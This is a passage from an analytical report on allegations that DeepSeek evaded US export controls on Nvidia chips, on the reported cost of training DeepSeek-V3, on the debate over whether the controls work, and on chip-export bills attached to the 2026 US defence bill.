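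"Workarounds" also covers buying through shell companies, which is evasion, and renting chips abroad, which was generally lawful at the time, as Martina and Nellis noted. The week before, Malaysia's trade ministry had said it was investigating whether a Chinese company was training language models there on servers with Nvidia chips. The ministry did not name the company.

In a September 2025 paper in Nature, DeepSeek said it had trained R1 on 512 H800s for $294,000, on top of what it had already spent on V3, Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters. SemiAnalysis had found the earlier absence of these figures suspicious. DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, which it had used for early experiments with a smaller model.

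That admission does not suggest wrongdoing, because High-Flyer had bought A100s while they were legal. But it shows that DeepSeek can describe a training run without mentioning all the chips it owns. So the Nature paper is evidence of how DeepSeek trained R1, but little evidence of whether the company had H100s elsewhere.

### The Blackwell allegation

In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six people with knowledge of the matter. They said DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells, a newer Nvidia chip. The smugglers first sent the chips to data centres in countries that were allowed to buy them. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), they waited until the server makers had inspected the equipment, then took the servers apart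 and shipped the pieces to China.

Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centers" and had received no tips about them. Gizmodo reports that the company called the details "far-fetched".

On February 23, 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells. The official said the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia, China. This charge was more serious than the one in June because no lawful arrangement, such as renting chips abroad, could explain it. Washington had barred Blackwell shipments to China, and the official said, "we're not shipping Blackwells to China." Nvidia declined to comment this time, and DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy criticised "expansive use of export controls" in general terms.

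Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) calls the interview the US government's "confirmation" of the earlier report. That word is too strong, because the official would not say how the government got its information. The government may have had satellite images or intercepted messages, which would make the official's statement independent support, but it may instead have spoken to some of the same six people as The Information. The official also would not say how DeepSeek got the chips. The most useful new detail is the location, since a large data centre is hard to hide and other people can look for it.

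The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of American chips and claim to have trained the model on Huawei's. This may be correct, but it makes the allegation harder to test. If DeepSeek named Huawei chips and outsiders found no sign of Nvidia's, that would be consistent with both the official's prediction and DeepSeek's innocence. Two other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had given Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, several weeks of early access to the new model, V4. Reuters could not determine why. Early access helps a chipmaker run a finished model efficiently, but it is little evidence of which chips trained the model.

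Chris McGuire, who had worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, immediately said that China's leading AI companies were "brazenly violating" the controls and would not keep any promise to avoid military uses. Reuters had written only that the training "could represent a violation". The administration was then deciding whether DeepSeek could buy H200s, so the allegation was relevant to policy before anyone outside government could examine it.

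### How the claims hardened

Later accounts of these stories left out qualifications. In September 2025, Baptista's article said "U.S. officials" had told Reuters in June about large volumes of H100s that DeepSeek procured after the controls began. In the June story, one official described the volumes, and three sources, whom Reuters did not call officials, described the timing. Baptista's article also omitted the sources' point that the number was far below 50,000.

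Politicians went further. In March 2026, Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) quoted the Republican congressman Brian Mast as referring to "another incident last month where China smuggled in Blackwell chips". Mast also listed DeepSeek among companies "who work for the Chinese military". Both claims had come from officials who gave no public evidence. The same week, the Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Those charges make large-scale smuggling easier to believe, but prosecutors will have to prove them in court, which nobody has had to do for the claims about DeepSeek.

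Reuters later obtained firmer evidence of the US government's view. In April 2026, Satter (2026) reported on a cable in which the State Department told diplomats to warn other countries about Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, copying American AI models through distillation. Reuters had seen the cable and could quote it. The cable is reliable evidence of the government's instructions, but its accusations need separate evidence.

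Two people then told Reuters that in 2025 an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Reuters' *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reports that the department had still not published the listing by June 2026. More than 100 other companies' listings were also pending. Other people familiar with the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

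If the two sources are right, the case against DeepSeek had persuaded other departments besides State, because the committee also includes Commerce, Defense and Energy. The sources did not say which allegations had persuaded the committee. Without the delay, American companies would have needed a licence to ship goods or software to DeepSeek, and the government would probably have refused it. DeepSeek would also have lost its general freedom to rent advanced chips abroad, one of the "workarounds" that the official had complained about a year earlier.

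## What DeepSeek shows about export controls, and what Congress did

The unnamed officials and sources who spoke to Reuters offered the public no technical evidence about DeepSeek's chips. DeepSeek had already published some in December 2024, a month before it released R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company trained V3 in enough detail for outsiders to check part of the arithmetic.

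### What the $5.6 million covers

V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads. DeepSeek reports that each trillion took 180,000 GPU-hours, which makes 2,664,000 for the main training run. It spent another 119,000 on teaching the model to handle longer documents and 5,000 on post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The total is 2,788,000 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek's cluster had 2,048 H800s:

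- 2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours, or about 57 days
- 2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

The $2 is an assumed hourly rent for an H800, not a price DeepSeek paid. The company states that the sum leaves out its earlier research and its ablation experiments, in which engineers change one part of a model to see the effect. The sum also leaves out salaries and hardware purchases. CSIS cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer together spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times the sum. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from an early model in the R1 series, and the table of costs doesn't list that model's training.

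DeepSeek was open about the main exclusions, so the figure is misleading only if someone treats it as the cost of building a company like DeepSeek. The figure also looks plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training costs to V3 and estimates about 2.5 million GPU-hours, some 10% below DeepSeek's number. Its dollar estimate is only $2.9 million, because it assumes cheaper computing. Anyone can count the parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) in the released version of V3, but the check also relies on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text.

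V3 still took remarkably little computing to train, and DeepSeek did not need a hidden stock of chips to achieve this. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, needed 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11 times as many as V3 needed. Much of the difference probably comes from V3's design, a mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, while Llama uses all 405 billion, about 11 times as many.

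### Why the model does not reveal the chips

On April 18, 2025, two days after the House committee published its report, the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* addressed the charge that DeepSeek had evaded export controls. The analysts had "no technical evidence" that it had. They could not confirm that DeepSeek had used 2,048 H800s, but they calculated that its methods would produce the reported efficiency on that hardware.

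A finished model is a file of numbers, and training on H100s can produce much the same file as training on H800s. To test DeepSeek's account properly, a laboratory would have to buy H800s, rewrite the company's low-level software and see whether training sped up by the claimed factor of about 45. The Virginia analysts thought this would take too much time and money. Simulation would be cheaper but inconclusive. They suggested looking at a company's electricity use, materials and staffing instead.

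One clue in the software is DeepSeek's scheduling system, which keeps each chip calculating while data travels between chips and so hides much of the delay from slow links. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson's argument that many of DeepSeek's improvements suit chips with links as slow as the H800's. Engineers with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to do this work, though still some, because mixture-of-experts models exchange a lot of data on any hardware. The software is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, but it does not rule out H100s at another site.

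### Failure, delay, success or evasion

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that the export controls had failed and had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own technology. Huang has a commercial interest, but people without one have made similar arguments. The law professor Angela Zhang, whom CSIS quotes, wrote that the United States had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation by limiting access to chips. The University of Virginia analysts also thought that controls could erode the American advantage by driving rivals to innovate. They pointed out that the system was developed to keep weapons technology from weaker countries such as Iran and North Korea, and that it is less effective against China, the world's second-largest economy.

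Gregory Allen gives three replies in the CSIS paper. Every leading AI company was already trying to become more efficient, because efficiency saves money. Nobody knows how far ahead China would be without the controls. And Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so selling chips to China would have left fewer for customers elsewhere, mostly American ones. If Allen is right about the shortage, Nvidia's complaint about lost sales is weaker. His first reply is incomplete, because pressure can change what engineers work on even if they would have worked on efficiency anyway. Allen accepts that the H800's limits shaped DeepSeek's research. But American companies can copy DeepSeek's published methods, and they have more chips to use them on.

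Allen himself thinks the controls came late and left gaps. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made the same case about the H20 shortly before the government restricted it in April 2025. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. IFP argued that inference had become central to developing models since officials drew up the controls, and calculated that the H20 was 20% faster at inference than the banned H100.

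IFP also argued that many of these sales were probably illegal already. US rules forbid supplying even a permitted chip if the exporter has reason to believe that it will go into a Chinese supercomputer above a certain size. To stay under the limit, the three buyers would have had to spread their H20s over about 500 data centres. IFP thought the cluster that trained V3 had probably exceeded the limit too. It gave the training time as four months, twice what DeepSeek reported, but correcting this doesn't weaken its argument, because doing the same work in half the time takes twice as many chips. If IFP is right, exporting H800s could be illegal even when the chip itself is permitted, which makes it harder to tell a gap in the rules from a breach of them.

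A weakness of this view is that its supporters can explain almost any Chinese success after the fact by pointing to a chip that officials should have restricted sooner. The H20 came from Nvidia's redesign after the 2023 correction.

Dario Amodei drew a more favourable conclusion about export controls in a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek. He argued that future AI systems would need millions of chips, and that DeepSeek's tens of thousands did not show that China could get that many. Amodei runs a competitor, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made a similar point in a July 2024 interview, saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang had also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same result, which CSIS takes as a reference to the H800's slower links.

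That penalty is significant but not crippling. The research group Epoch AI, which CSIS cites, estimates that better algorithms make computing power about three times as productive each year. At that rate, a two- to fourfold penalty equals roughly eight to 15 months of progress. The penalty may have been smaller by the end of 2024, because DeepSeek reported that V3's software hid nearly all the delay caused by moving data. The limit on the total number of chips may have mattered more. After R1's release, DeepSeek had outages and stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it lacked the capacity to serve everyone.

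The House committee and the unnamed US officials emphasised evasion of the controls. The engineering evidence does not confirm their charge, since V3 could have been trained on H800s alone. Evasion would not show that the controls are useless either, because smuggling adds cost, delay and risk. The controls may have come late, still hurt DeepSeek, and then given it a reason to evade them.

### What would separate the explanations

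Invoices and delivery addresses would be the most useful evidence for determining whether DeepSeek got its chips before the rules covered them or by evading the rules. Investigators could use electricity records to test the later allegation about a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but the records would be less useful for identifying the chips inside it unless investigators also knew how many there were.

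It is harder to find out whether the controls held DeepSeek back. The $5.6 million figure leaves out failed experiments and the computing used to serve users, which a complete account would have to include. DeepSeek's later models offer another test. Huang's case would be stronger if they kept pace with American models using only lawful or Chinese chips, and Amodei's would be stronger if they fell behind as the H800s aged. If they kept pace using smuggled Blackwells, as the US official alleged in February 2026, the lesson would be mainly about enforcement.

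Reuters gave these explanations unequal space. Martina and Nellis built their June 2025 story around evasion and remote access, and presented the possibility that lawful chips had been enough mainly through Nvidia's denial. This is probably because their source was a State Department official, who would have more reason to accuse a foreign company of dodging the rules than to say that Washington wrote them badly. In other Reuters stories, Alper reported the lawmakers' complaint about the H20, Jimmy Goodrich said that DeepSeek would be more capable with more computing power, and Nellis later described Nvidia's help with lawful H800s. None of these stories featured a comparable advocate for the argument that the controls had backfired.

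### Selling more chips

Anyone who thinks the controls have failed will want to relax them, and the Trump administration did so in part. It let H20 sales resume in the summer of 2025, opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026 and granted licences in May.

Weak sales of Nvidia's H200 in China are poor evidence that the country no longer needs American hardware. Nvidia said the H200 licences had not attracted much interest, and Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter. That is less than one would expect if Chinese companies were desperate for chips. Yet in November 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad before Washington could stop them. They may have preferred newer chips in a foreign data centre to older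 ones at home, and Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency may also have discouraged purchases.

Washington's approval of nearly 900,000 chips did not mean they were sold. *Congress Steps Towards Tighter Limits on AI Chip Sales to China* (2026), an article in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, reports that Nvidia told investors in November that it had stopped selling licensed H200s and that they should expect no revenue from China. Nvidia had still earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

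### How the chip bills reached the defence bill

Meanwhile, Congress was moving towards tighter controls. Members attached their bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Lawmakers use it to carry measures that might fail alone. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described a move in July to add three export-control measures to the bill. China's government said such laws would disrupt the semiconductor industry.

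By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The full Senate postponed its work on the bill until after the November elections. Democrats used the delay to attack Trump during Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit in September. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer accused Trump of negotiating away the controls. A White House spokesman replied that the administration had the "most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

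Huang then briefly lost his job, resigning in November after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. The scandal became part of the debate over exports because she had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. On November 12 the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that he favoured limiting China's access and saw "a developing consensus in Congress", according to an unsigned Reuters story in The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). A Senate aide told Reuters that Republicans were keen to put the restrictions in the defence bill.

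Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary agreement on December 3. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that he had not signalled support before. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that shortly afterwards Scott opened a hearing at which Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huang's admission supports the general case for enforcement but did not concern DeepSeek in particular.

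| Bill | What it would do | Position on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, let Congress block other licences within 30 days and restrict remote access | Agreed for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or stock monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Agreed for the defence bill |
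| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China | Agreed for the defence bill, with softer terms |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department power to stop Chinese companies renting chips abroad | Not one of the three agreed bills |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Keep Chinese and other adversaries' AI models out of federal agencies | Not one of the three agreed bills |

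Both chambers still had to pass the final text, and Trump had to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to accept almost anything in the bill because he wanted its military funding. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. But in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had kept an earlier chip measure, the Gain AI Act, out of the defence bill.

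### What the bills would fix

The AI Overwatch Act responds to the complaint that the executive branch acts too slowly or gives too much away. Its ban on Blackwell-class chips would mostly write existing policy into law, since Trump has repeatedly said China should not have them. Giving Congress 30 days to block licences is a larger change, because that power would cover chips such as the H200. But it would not have stopped DeepSeek from buying H800s in 2023, because those chips didn't need a licence. Lawmakers would still depend on the Bureau of Industry and Security to notice the next redesigned chip.

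The Chip Security Act is meant to stop evasion of export controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. One way to track a chip, which IFP recommends, is for a trusted server to send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip is nearby. This could expose diverted servers, because their chips would no longer reply from the right country. It would do little about chips already in China.

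Industry groups whose members include Nvidia and OpenAI objected that even the impression of US government control would make foreign customers distrust American products. They had also argued that tracking was untested and perhaps impossible. On November 30 Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Nvidia's monitoring software. This weakens the argument that tracking might be impossible, though it does not prove that anyone can build a system smugglers cannot defeat.

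The MATCH Act targets China's ability to make its own chips, a problem that the argument over DeepSeek's chips tends to obscure. Allen thinks the controls can succeed only if the United States both limits smuggling and prevents Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC from producing a good substitute for Nvidia's chips. The bill gives allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking machines before Washington imposes its own. It matters most to the Dutch company ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators softened one provision so that ASML could service restricted machines there with US permission, rather than being completely banned from doing so.

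The Remote Access Security Act was not among the three agreed bills, but the Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 already restricts large-scale renting, and the AI Overwatch Act also has provisions on remote access. A law would be harder for a later administration to withdraw than a departmental rule.

None of these measures stops Americans from using a Chinese model once it exists. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025 to keep such models out of federal agencies. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees turned to private companies. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) reports that the chairs found American businesses, including Airbnb and DoorDash, adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, capable and easy to adapt. The chairs warned that removing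 the models later would take years. They wanted to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to develop American open models as an alternative. Most private companies would still be free to choose Chinese models, so the American ones would have to compete on price and quality.
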